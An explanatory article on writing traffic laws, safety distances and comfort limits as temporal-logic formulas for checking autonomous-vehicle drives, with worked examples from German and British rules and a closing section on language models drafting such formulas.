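# Formal specifications of traffic rules, safety margins and passenger comfort for evaluating autonomous vehicles

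## What a driving specification says and what it is checked against

A formal specification of driving is a set of rules for good driving, written as mathematical formulas precise enough for a computer to check a drive against them. Researchers and developers use these specifications to evaluate autonomous vehicles. The rules come from traffic law, engineering judgements about safe distances and what passengers find comfortable, but a computer can check few of them as originally worded. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) attributed this difficulty, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, to the fact that a vehicle's behaviour is described by positions, velocities and accelerations, while traffic rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance".

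A car is driving along a street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van stopped at the kerb takes up 1.2 m of its lane. The car slows down, moves left until it is 0.8 m over the centre line, passes the van and returns to its lane. Nobody is coming the other way. Most drivers would probably say the drive was lawful, safe and comfortable, but would find it hard to name exactly what they had checked.

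The *ego vehicle* is the car under evaluation. A *trace* is the record of its drive as a time series of positions, speeds and other signals. Here is an invented trace of the van episode, with one sample per second. Overhang is how far the left side of the car extends past the line, and it is negative while the car is inside its lane.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Overhang (m) | Gap to van (m) | Past the van? |
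|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.6 | 34.0 | no |
| 1 | 9 | −0.6 | 24.5 | no |
| 2 | 8 | −0.2 | 16.0 | no |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 8.5 | no |
| 4 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | no |
| 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| 6 | 7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | yes |
| 7 | 8 | −0.1 | 9.5 | yes |
| 8 | 9 | −0.6 | 18.0 | yes |

One sample per second is too coarse for real use. At 7 m/s the car travels 7 m between rows, so a table like this could miss the moment of least clearance.

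A *predicate* is a basic statement about the trace at one moment that is either true or false, such as "the overhang is greater than zero" or "the gap is at least 0.5 m". Many predicates require more than a comparison with one column. For example, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) defines a predicate for dense traffic that is true when a vehicle is closer than a chosen radius to at least a chosen number of others.

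The choice of predicate can determine whether a violation is found. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of driving rules and simulated scenarios, formalises the duty to stay on the correct side of the road in two ways. The default requires the vehicle's whole outline to be on the correct side, while the alternative checks only its centre point. If the car in the example is 1.8 m wide, part of its outline is on the wrong side from second 3 to second 6 but its centre never crosses the line, so only the default finds a violation.

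Predicates also depend on what the record contains. Whether the car was allowed to cross the line depends partly on whether the line was solid or broken, which the table does not record. Without that information, even a good formula cannot determine whether the crossing was lawful. Esterle and colleagues assume that the speed limit, road type and special lane types are available to their predicates, typically from a map.

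### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Predicates describe single moments, and driving rules are mostly about stretches of time. *Temporal logic* is a formal language that joins predicates with words for time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the variant that dominates here, *signal temporal logic* (STL), whose predicates are inequalities over real-valued signals. Its grammar fits on one line:

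φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a, b] φ₂

A formula φ is thus either a predicate μ, or the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time interval. The times a and b count from the moment of evaluation. "Or" and "if … then" follow from negation and "and" in the usual way. "Eventually" (F) and "always" (G, for "globally") are abbreviations:

F[a, b] φ = true U[a, b] φ

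G[a, b] φ = ¬F[a, b] ¬φ

A formula is true or false at a particular moment of a particular trace, and a drive satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

"Always" is the simplest to evaluate. G[a, b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b. A speed limit of 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, becomes

G[0 s, 8 s] (speed < 13.9)

and the example satisfies it. "The car stays in its lane", G[0 s, 8 s] (overhang ≤ 0), is false, and the single sample at second 3 would have been enough to make it so. "The car keeps at least half a metre from the van" is true; with one metre in place of half a metre it is false, because of the sample at second 5. A simple comfort rule, that the car never brakes or accelerates along the road by more than 2 m/s², comes out true, since the speed never changes by more than 1 m/s from one row to the next.

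The "eventually" formula F[a, b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b. On its own, it can express a deadline, such as the car reaching its destination within ten minutes. Inside an "always", it can require a response each time something happens, such as the car being back in its lane within 3 seconds whenever it is over the line.

G[0 s, 8 s] (overhang > 0 → F[0 s, 3 s] (overhang ≤ 0))

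A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace and reports whether each formula holds. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe a procedure for complete recordings that works from the inside of the formula outwards. It computes the truth of each predicate over the whole trace, then of each larger part, and ends with the formula itself. For the rule above the intermediate results look like this:

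| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| In lane at some point in the next 3 s | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "If over the line, then back within 3 s" | true | true | true | false | true | true | true | true | true |

The outer "always" requires the last row to be true at every second, but the row is false at second 3 because the car does not return until second 7. With a bound of 5 seconds instead of 3, the row is true throughout and the drive passes.

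"Until" joins two conditions. φ₁ U[a, b] φ₂ is true at t if φ₂ becomes true at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ holds all the way from t to t′. Suppose that a car which has moved out must keep to 7.5 m/s or less until it is past the van, and must get past within 5 seconds:

(speed ≤ 7.5) U[0 s, 5 s] (past the van)

This is true at second 3, because the car travels at 7 m/s until it is past the van at second 6. It would be false if the car sped up beside the van, or if it stayed slow but never got past.

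Published definitions of "until" differ in small ways that can change the result. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which defines STL over sampled traces, requires φ₁ to hold at the moment of evaluation, while Maler and Ničković do not, a difference of one sample. A larger difference arises when the interval opens later than the present. The original definition requires φ₁ to hold from now on, but *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) adopts, for convenience, a version that requires it only once the interval has opened. For example, if the slow-passing rule is evaluated at second 1 with the interval from 2 s to 6 s, it is false under the original definition because the car is still doing 9 m/s at second 1, but true under the modified one because the interval opens at second 3 and the car is slow enough from then on. Comparing two monitors therefore requires checking which definition each implements.

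The result of a check can also depend on when the recording ends. Maler and Ničković require the second condition of an "until" to come true before the end of the signal. The same requirement applies to "eventually", so a recording that stopped at second 5, with the car still over the line, would count as a failure to return. Under the same definitions, "always" covers only the recorded moments, so a log that ends just before a crash satisfies "always no collision".

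Existing rule sets rely heavily on the operator "always". Of the 19 driving rules that Chang and colleagues collected, 14 are STL formulas. Thirteen of these begin with "always", and the other, reaching the destination, begins with "eventually". They wrote the remaining five, including lane keeping and comfort, as quantities to minimise.

In formal methods, any formula of the type "something undesired never happens" is called a *safety specification*, a name that can mislead. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, although leaving the lane is often acceptable. The van episode violates that specification but endangers nobody. Chang and colleagues describe a case from real traffic in which a scooter rider fell from the bike lane into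 the path of a Waymo vehicle, which swerved left to avoid the rider and nearly entered the oncoming side. Violating a single formula is therefore not enough to show that a drive was bad, and evaluators need to order the rules by importance, for example in a *rulebook*, before they can judge the drive overall.

### Order, time and quantity

STL grew out of older logics that are still used for traffic rules. One of these, linear temporal logic (LTL), has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", but without time intervals. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that depends only on the order of events: whenever someone is walking on the road, a car must slow down until that person has reached the sidewalk. LTL also has the operator "next", which refers to the following step of the trace. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) explains that STL has no such operator because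 "next" has no precise meaning in continuous time.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to LTL, so that a rule can require a car to stop within 5 seconds. This matters a lot for driving, because in plain LTL the duty to return to the lane becomes "whenever the car is over the line, it eventually returns". A car that drove on the wrong side for a minute before returning would satisfy that rule.

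STL keeps the intervals and adds numerical inequalities to the formula. In LTL and MTL, "over the line" is usually just a label, and separate software decides when it applies. Putting the inequality in the formula lets a reader see the threshold and dispute it. It also makes it possible to measure by how much a drive met or missed a rule, a number called *robustness*. In the example, the 0.8 m gap exceeds the half-metre minimum by 0.3 m.

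In practice the logics are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Esterle and colleagues wrote their rules in LTL, but they compute the predicates from observed scenes using their own thresholds, so the rules still depend on numerical values. Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road, mainly because of robustness, but some of the most detailed formalisations of German law are in MTL. The choice of logic probably affects the verdict on a given drive less than the choice of predicates and thresholds does.

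### Judging, warning and planning

The same formula can be used to judge a finished drive, to warn during a drive or to plan one. To judge the van episode, a monitor evaluates each formula once on the complete trace. It does not need to predict anything or run in real time. A simulated drive leaves the same kind of trace, so the same method applies. Esterle and colleagues connect this use with legal work, in which researchers analyse recorded traces to establish who is liable.

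A monitor on board the vehicle has a harder task because it must check the rule during the drive. At second 5, the car has been over the line for 2 of the 5 seconds the rule allows, so the monitor must either wait or predict whether the car will break the rule. Mehdipour and colleagues report that online monitoring is nevertheless the prevalent form in autonomous driving, because a result after the drive may come too late for the vehicle to recover or shut down.

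A planner uses the formula as a condition on drives that have not happened yet. At second 1 it might compare stopping behind the van with going round it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the two usual options, which are to treat a rule as a hard constraint or to attach a penalty to breaking it. If lane keeping is a hard constraint, the car would wait behind the van until the van left. With a penalty, it may go round if the penalty for leaving the lane is smaller than the penalty for waiting.

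Evaluation checks a finished drive, so a good result applies only to that drive. Maler and Ničković note that monitoring catches faults without guaranteeing that a system is correct. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee by reasoning over every possible behaviour of a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. If the van episode passes the monitor's check, that result covers nine samples of one drive and does not show what the car would have done had a cyclist been coming the other way.

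### A short history

Maler and Ničković applied STL to electronic circuits, and its use for traffic came later. In 2015 Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* encoded part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, for highway driving, with the aim of settling who is accountable after a collision. It used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In 2017 Rizaldi and colleagues formalized German overtaking rules in LTL and also used Isabelle to generate the monitor's code. In the same year Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of minimum safe distances and proper responses. In 2019 Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues encoded RSS in STL. Later work covered larger parts of German law. In 2020 Esterle and colleagues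 formalized rules for dual carriageways, and *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, drew on court decisions as well as the statute and the Vienna Convention. In 2022 *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covered intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. By 2026 Chang and colleagues had built a benchmark that combines formal rules, an explicit order of priority among them and a library of simulated scenarios, to their knowledge the first to do so.

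## Writing a traffic law as a temporal-logic formula

People wrote most of the existing traffic-rule formulas by hand, starting from the text of the law, though language models can now draft them too, as the next section describes. For German interstates, Maierhofer and colleagues split the work into four steps. They gather material on a rule from the statute, the courts and lawyers, restate the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, define the predicates this sentence needs, and join the predicates with temporal operators. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language sentence without knowing any logic. As a fifth step, both this group and Esterle and colleagues tried their formulas on actual drives.

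Traffic law is imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases despite a lack of evidence, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out, and precise limits would make that harder. An autonomous vehicle records its surroundings, so a monitor can apply a much more precise rule to it, but someone other than the legislator then has to choose the exact limits.

### Choosing the text and settling its terms

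The first choice is between the Vienna Convention and national law. The Convention covers many countries, but Maierhofer and colleagues considered it too general to formalise easily. They drew mostly on the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO), along with court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. One paragraph of the StVO can yield several rules. For instance, § 4(1) covers both how much distance a driver must keep and when the driver may brake, so it became two formulas.

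Formalizing a traffic law also involves deciding which situations to leave out. Maierhofer and colleagues, in their rules for intersections, and Esterle and colleagues both left out pedestrians and cyclists, so a car could satisfy every formula in either set and still cut off a cyclist. Maierhofer and colleagues also ignored buses, rail vehicles and signals from police officers, and assumed that the ego vehicle has a clear view. Esterle and colleagues also left out limited visibility and the use of indicators.

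Court decisions settle some of the vague terms. The StVO does not define overtaking, and Rizaldi and colleagues had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and returning. Esterle and colleagues found a 1968 ruling under which passing is enough. Under that definition, a car that stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car on its left has overtaken on the wrong side. The StVO also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the vehicle being passed. A court had set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other.

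For many terms there was no figure to borrow, and the researchers chose one:

| Term | Threshold | Rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially faster, when overtaking | 10 km/h | Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | at least 8 road users within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
| Congestion | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates |
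| Only slightly faster than traffic to the left | less than 20 km/h | Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | 54 km/h or more below the applicable speed | Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates |
| Braking abruptly, with no vehicle ahead | deceleration above 2 m/s² | Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates |

Only the first of these numbers is supported by a court ruling, and that ruling concerned trucks. The others are reasonable guesses, so any verdict that depends on one of them partly reflects that guess.

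### A stop sign, from statute to formula

German law requires a driver at a stop sign (sign 206) to stop and give way. Maierhofer and colleagues split this into two rules. They put the duty to give way into a general priority rule, which also covers yield signs and priority roads. They made the duty to stop a separate, more concrete rule, which roughly requires the ego vehicle to stop in front of the stop line for at least a certain time before entering the intersection.

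The predicates refer to a digital map as well as to the car. The map divides each lane into short pieces called *lanelets*, each of which links to the pieces before and after it and can refer to a stop line, a traffic sign or a traffic light. The rule needs five predicates:

- *standstill*: the speed is between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s. The margin allows for measurement error.
- *line in front*: a lanelet that the car occupies in its driving direction has a stop line, the line lies ahead of the car, and it is less than 1 m away.
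- *passing the line*: "line in front" is true now and false at the next sample.
- *at stop sign*: a lanelet that the car occupies in its driving direction refers to sign 206.
- *light ahead*: the car's own lanelet, or one it can reach by driving on, has a traffic light that is switched on.

The formula also needs an operator that looks backwards. O φ, for "once", is true if φ was true at some earlier moment. With it, the rule is

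G( (passing the line ∧ at stop sign ∧ ¬light ahead) → O( G[0 s, 3 s] (line in front ∧ standstill) ) )

The formula requires that whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light, it has already stood still within a metre of the line for three seconds.

The maximum speed that counts as stopped (0.1 m/s), the minimum duration of the stop (3 s) and the maximum distance from the line (1 m) are not in the statute. Maierhofer and colleagues describe all three settings as user-defined. In the following invented example, a vehicle approaches the line and satisfies the rule, again with one sample per second. The distance is from the front bumper to the line.

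| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Line in front | Standstill | Both, for the next 3 s | Passing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.6 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | no | no | yes |
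| 7 | 2 | −1.4 | no | no | no | no |

The car passes the line at second 6, so the rule applies only at that moment. Looking back from there, the monitor finds that the car stood still for three seconds starting at second 2, so the drive satisfies the rule.

Small changes reverse the verdict. The car would have failed if it had moved off at second 4, after waiting two seconds. It would also have failed if it had crept forward at 0.2 m/s throughout, or if it had waited a full minute 1.2 m short of the line, which most people would probably call a proper stop. Researchers have not settled on a speed threshold either. The same group had used 0.01 m/s for standstill on interstates, a tenth of the value here. At that threshold, a little noise in the position signal could cause a stationary car to be classified as moving.

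The British rule comes out differently. Under rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, drivers must stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, reproduce an earlier version of it in LTL, the core of which is

stop U (safe gap ∧ (safe gap U enter))

This formula sets no minimum duration, so a one-second stop would be enough. Also, under the usual definition of "until", φ₁ U φ₂ is true at once if φ₂ is already true, whether or not φ₁ ever holds. A car that reaches an empty junction has its safe gap immediately, so it satisfies the formula without stopping, although the Highway Code requires a stop regardless of traffic. The German formula avoids this problem by requiring that the car has already completed a stop.

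### Testing the formula

The German formula also has weak points, which are easier to find with examples than by reading it. If a recording has ten samples per second, a car doing 50 km/h covers 1.4 m between samples. When the distance to the line is measured from the front bumper, the recording may have no sample of the car within the last metre before the line. "Passing the line" is then never true, so the rule never applies and the car satisfies it. A driver who ignores the sign at full speed might therefore satisfy the rule, even though one who rolls through at walking pace would violate it. A higher sampling rate or a wider zone would fix this.

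"Once" also has no time limit, and the formula does not distinguish between stop lines. In a long recording with two stop signs, a proper stop at the first would therefore satisfy the formula at the second, even if the vehicle ran it. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that each scenario contains a single intersection, so this does not affect their results, but anyone applying the formula to a whole journey would first have to split the recording by intersection.

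They tested their rules on recordings from two real intersections and on simulated traffic. Since this data may lack some situations, they also built scenarios by hand for every rule. In one, a car coming from the right fails to give way at a junction with priority signs while a car from the left stops correctly, so the expected verdict on each car is known beforehand. Without such scenarios, a good result can mean very little. On the interstate recordings, for example, every vehicle satisfied the rules against stopping, reversing and blocking the emergency lane, but none of those situations occurred in the data. This shows that the formulas raise no false alarms, but not whether they would detect a violation.

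Esterle and colleagues similarly used recorded traffic to find errors in their predicates, and they suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably means the formula is wrong. They also count violations only while a rule's condition is met. Their rule for safe lane changes applies only at the instant a car crosses a lane boundary, so drivers seemed almost never to break it when violations were measured over the whole recording. About one in four lane changes broke the rule.

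This kind of check would catch errors that are easy to miss on paper. In the interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, the published definition of "unnecessary braking" has the form "if the car is braking, then …", but they must have meant "the car is braking and …". An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so under the definition as written, every car that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily. Their software evidently doesn't follow this definition, since about 95% of the vehicles complied. But someone who reimplemented the rule from the paper would get meaningless results, and would notice only on running it.

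### Encoding exceptions

Most traffic rules have exceptions, and the usual way to handle them is to add their negations to the rule's condition. Esterle and colleagues do this systematically by separating each rule into a premise and a conclusion, searching the statute for exceptions, and adding the negation of each one to the premise. In the stop-sign formula, "¬light ahead" is a negated exception of this kind.

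The ban on passing on the right shows how this accumulates. It does not apply on diverging lanes, on acceleration lanes or in dense traffic. It does not apply in built-up areas either, unless the road is a motorway. The premise is therefore

¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense traffic ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

and the conclusion is that the car must not go from behind another vehicle, along its right side, to in front of it. The brackets matter. Without them, being on a motorway would be enough to activate the rule, and the exception for dense traffic would no longer work there.

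Maierhofer and colleagues put the exceptions to their version of this rule in the conclusion instead. If the ego vehicle is faster than a vehicle to its left, then one of the exceptions must hold, for example that the other vehicle is in congestion and the ego vehicle is only slightly faster. The two styles are logically equivalent, since "if p and not e, then c" is true in the same cases as "if p, then c or e". But the choice affects statistics that count only moments when the premise holds, because exempt moments are excluded in the first style and count as successes in the second.

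Some exceptions expire. When another car cuts in, the ego vehicle suddenly has too small a gap through no fault of its own, and it needs time to fall back. The interstate rule set gives it three seconds:

G( (same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O[0 s, 3 s] (cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in)) → safe distance )

P means "at the previous sample", so "cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in" picks out the moment at which a cut-in begins. A cut-in means that the other car occupies more than one lane, one of them the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's path. The monitor evaluates the formula separately for every other vehicle, so the exemption covers only the car that cut in. The three seconds start when that car first crosses into the lane. If it takes four seconds to complete the manoeuvre, the ego vehicle's allowance runs out before the other car has finished. (How to calculate the safe distance is a subject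 for a later section.)

Rules involving emergency vehicles are harder to formalize. Manas and Paschke's *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* starts from the rule that a car at a red light must stop before the line. It then extends the rule so that the car must either be stopped before the line or be crossing it with a priority vehicle behind. The paper tests this on two versions of one scenario. In the first, the ego vehicle crosses the line to let the priority vehicle through, and in the second it stays where it is and the priority vehicle runs into it. The paper treats the second as a violation, but the formula as printed is still true in that case, because a car that stays behind the line meets the first alternative. Requiring the car to make way, rather than just allowing it to, would take a second formula, such as "if a priority vehicle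 is behind and there is room to move, make way within a few seconds".

### Terms that resist encoding

Under § 3(2) of the StVO, no one may "without good reason, travel so slowly as to impede the flow of traffic". Maierhofer and colleagues formalised this by requiring the car to stay less than 15 m/s below its maximum permissible speed unless there is a slow vehicle ahead in its lane. The maximum takes account of the speed limit, the type of vehicle, how far the car can see and any lower speed limit ahead. With a limit of 120 km/h, any speed above 66 km/h satisfies this rule.

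The statute therefore leaves the list of good reasons open, while the formula includes only a few. A driver who slows to 50 km/h because of smoke across the road, a mattress in the next lane or a strange noise from the engine has a good reason that the formula omits. Any of these could be added as a predicate if the vehicle records it, but the list would never be complete. The rule on braking has the same problem, with higher stakes. It allows gentle braking when there is no vehicle ahead, braking not much harder than that of the vehicle ahead, and any braking once the gap to that vehicle is too small. All other braking counts as unnecessary. Because the rule's predicates refer only to other vehicles, a car that brakes hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road breaks the rule.

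Duties not to endanger or hinder others pose a different problem because they are about cause and effect. The Vienna Convention, as Esterle and colleagues quote it, describes giving way as not compelling other drivers to change direction or speed "abruptly". Deciding whether one driver compelled another requires knowing what the second would have done without the first, and a recording does not contain that. Maierhofer and colleagues instead treat one vehicle as causing another to brake if it is at most 15 m in front of it, along the other's path, and the other is slowing by at least 1 m/s². They also require the area where the two paths cross to stay clear for 1 second before the vehicle with priority arrives and 0.5 seconds after it leaves. These conditions are measurable, but they put the ego vehicle at fault when the other driver was slowing down for a turn anyway, and they miss a driver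 who swerves without braking.

Researchers sometimes formalize a weaker version of a rule. An overtaking driver must move back to the right "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues took "as soon" to mean the moment when there is a safe distance to the vehicle that will then be behind. Esterle and colleagues considered this too strict because there are many exceptions to keeping right. Their version only forbids moving back before that moment, so a driver who never moves back also satisfies it.

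At other times the formal version is stronger than the text. Rule 170 of the Highway Code tells drivers to "look all around before emerging". Schwammberger and Vaz Alves replaced this instruction with three conditions on the traffic: a safe gap beyond the junction, no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. They acknowledge that these cover more than the original phrase. The formal version is probably the better rule for an evaluator, because the Highway Code is meant to prevent collisions and a car can look all around and still hit somebody.

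### When two rules conflict

Formalising a traffic law can reveal contradictions in it. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time (the zipper merge). Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other because the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, does not make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way. Courts often split the blame for accidents during such merges. Esterle and colleagues formalised the zipper merge, left the right of way for later and called on the legislator to clarify the matter.

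In other cases the law specifies which rule prevails, and the formula only has to reflect it. A green arrow sign at a German traffic light allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping. Maierhofer and colleagues exempt right turns at such a sign from the red-light rule and govern them by the priority rule, in which the green arrow ranks lowest of all signs. When a junction has several signs, only the highest-ranking one counts, and supplementary signs outrank the general signs they accompany. For example, a priority-road sign on its own gives precedence to traffic going straight on, but if a plate below it shows the priority road bending left, traffic turning left takes precedence.

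These solutions require someone to notice each conflict. Vaz Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, propose to search for conflicts automatically. They represent each rule as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. As of 2022, they planned to run several of these side by side in UPPAAL, a program that explores all the combinations of states they can reach. They also argue that no single order of priority among rules can be right in every situation, whereas rulebooks, which a later section covers, rely on an order fixed in advance. They add that a vehicle needs a fallback when a traffic light is defective or dirt covers a sign, since otherwise it might wait forever.

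### Other logics

Temporal logic is good at expressing order and timing. Higher-order logic, one of the alternatives, can express general statements about functions and sets, such as "for every possible way of braking, the two cars do not collide". Rizaldi and Althoff used it to formalise parts of the Vienna Convention in Isabelle and, according to Esterle and colleagues, later used a theorem prover to show that their safe-distance predicate was correct. Such a proof covers every case, which no number of test drives can do. Higher-order logic can also be combined with temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues define their predicates in higher-order logic, with expressions such as "there is a lanelet such that …", and use MTL only to connect them over time.

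Spatial logics describe the layout of the road directly. In the logic of Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, called USL-TR, a formula describes a stretch of road, and the "chop" operator ⌢ divides the stretch into adjoining pieces. "There is a stop sign ahead of car E" becomes

⟨ re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d) ⌢ ob(Stop) ⟩

which means that somewhere in view there is the space that E occupies, then a free piece of road shorter than d, then a stop sign. A safe gap is a free piece at least as long as the car. An MTL formula would hide such arrangements inside a predicate. The logic describes only one moment at a time, however. To add time, the two authors place the spatial formulas on the transitions of timed automata. Their automaton for the British stop sign takes a car from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" and, once it has acknowledged the sign and found a safe gap, onto the junction. It leaves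 the act of stopping abstract, with no speed and no figures for its time limits, so it could not yet tell a full stop from a rolling one. Pedestrians are fixed points on the road, and there are no pavements, so the logic cannot express that somebody is about to cross.

Deontic logic has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, while a temporal formula only divides drives into those that satisfy it and those that do not. At a green arrow, a car that turns right and a car that waits both comply, and nothing in the formula shows that the first used a permission. This rarely matters for finding violations, since nobody can violate a permission, but it matters more for explaining a verdict or criticising a car that waits when it could go.

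*Defeasible* logic makes exceptions easier to maintain, because a rule applies unless a stronger one defeats it. An author could write "at a red light, drivers must wait" and "at a green arrow, drivers may turn right after stopping", then state separately that the second outranks the first. Adding an exception for ambulances would not require editing either rule, whereas in temporal logic the author would have to change the formula itself. Bhuiyan and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2020 to encode Queensland's overtaking rules. According to Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, the encoding resolves conflicts by setting priorities among the rules, and the system reports whether a driver is permitted or forbidden to overtake. Manas and Paschke object that the system covers only written rules and not the local habits that drivers learn from experience.

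A more recent proposal combines space, time and names. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, published in March, represent the road as a grid of cells. Their logic, HSTL, has operators for moving to the next time step and for looking one cell to the front, back, left or right. It also has two operators for names: @v jumps to the position called v, and ↓v gives the current position the name v. With SV standing for the ego vehicle and ○ for the next time step,

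@SV ↓v ○ @SV v

means "go to the ego vehicle, call its cell v, move one step forward in time, go to the ego vehicle again, and find it still in v". An STL formula can say that the speed is zero, but it has no means of its own to remember a place and refer back to it later. That would be useful for rules about returning to the lane a car started from, or about one car staying directly behind another.

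The grid also loses precision. A car that creeps forward within its cell looks the same as one standing still, so HSTL would miss many of the rolling stops that the German formula catches. HSTL is intended for highway planning and for generating test cases. The HSTL paper models manoeuvres such as following, overtaking and joining a platoon, and does not try to encode a statute. Checking one drive takes little computation, but searching for drives that satisfy a formula quickly comes to require a lot. With two cars on a grid of three lanes by five rows, there are more than 500 billion possible sequences of five steps. The paper's best algorithm greatly reduces the search by using what is known about how the cars move, but it is still recommended only for offline use.

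## Translating laws with language models and checking the result

Writing formulas by hand requires people who know both traffic law and logic, and they have to repeat the work for every country and every amendment. This is probably one reason the hand-written rule sets are small. Chang and colleagues' benchmark has 19 rules, whereas Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, obtained 310 provisions from just four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard. Researchers have therefore tried having large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, write the first draft of the formulas.

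### From a sentence to a formula

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) describes an early system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. A person first edits the legal text, merging fragments that refer to each other and replacing vague terms. The language model then receives an instruction, the list of permitted operators and predicates, and two worked examples. It splits the rule into fragments, chooses a predicate for each one and joins the predicates with operators. A separate parser checks that the result is grammatical. The model translates each rule five times, and the system keeps the most frequent answer.

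The worked examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. One of them is a rule that the ego vehicle must keep to the lane's speed limit, to the limit for its type of vehicle and to a speed at which it can still react to traffic regulations. Each of these becomes a predicate. The rule has no condition, so the formula needs no "if … then", and it has no exceptions, so "always" goes around the whole:

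G(keeps lane limit ∧ keeps vehicle-type limit ∧ keeps braking limit)

Manas and colleagues tested the system on 50 rules from German law and the Vienna Convention. They counted a translation as correct if it had the same meaning as their own formula, even if it looked different. GPT-4 got 72.9% right when the examples it was given included reasoning, and 43.8% when they didn't. These figures match 35 and 21 out of 48, so the scores presumably exclude the two rules used as examples. Three smaller open models scored between 23% and 50% when the examples included reasoning.

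All of GPT-4's formulas were syntactically valid. Most of its mistakes were wrong connectives, such as "and" instead of "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. All the models had trouble with long sentences and with rules whose logical structure differed from that of the examples.

Simplifying the rules before translation also removed some of the difficulty. § 3(1) of the StVO allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. Manas and colleagues replaced this with a requirement to stay below the maximum speed limit before giving the rule to the model. A car driving at 50 km/h on sheet ice in a 50 km/h zone does not exceed the limit, but it is hardly under control. No translation of the simplified sentence could restore the requirement to keep control.

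### Unstated facts and local conditions

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to translate rules without tidying them. They had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions, all about the solid white line, into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and if–then rules. One of these rules is that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking.

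Their prompt has four stages. The model first lists who acts, what they do, under what conditions, whether the rule is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and any unstated assumptions. For the overtaking rule, these assumptions include that the road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. The model then describes the scene in ordinary language, writes the Prolog code with a short explanation, and puts everything into a standard format. The resulting code prohibits overtaking using the oncoming lane but allows it within the driver's own lane.

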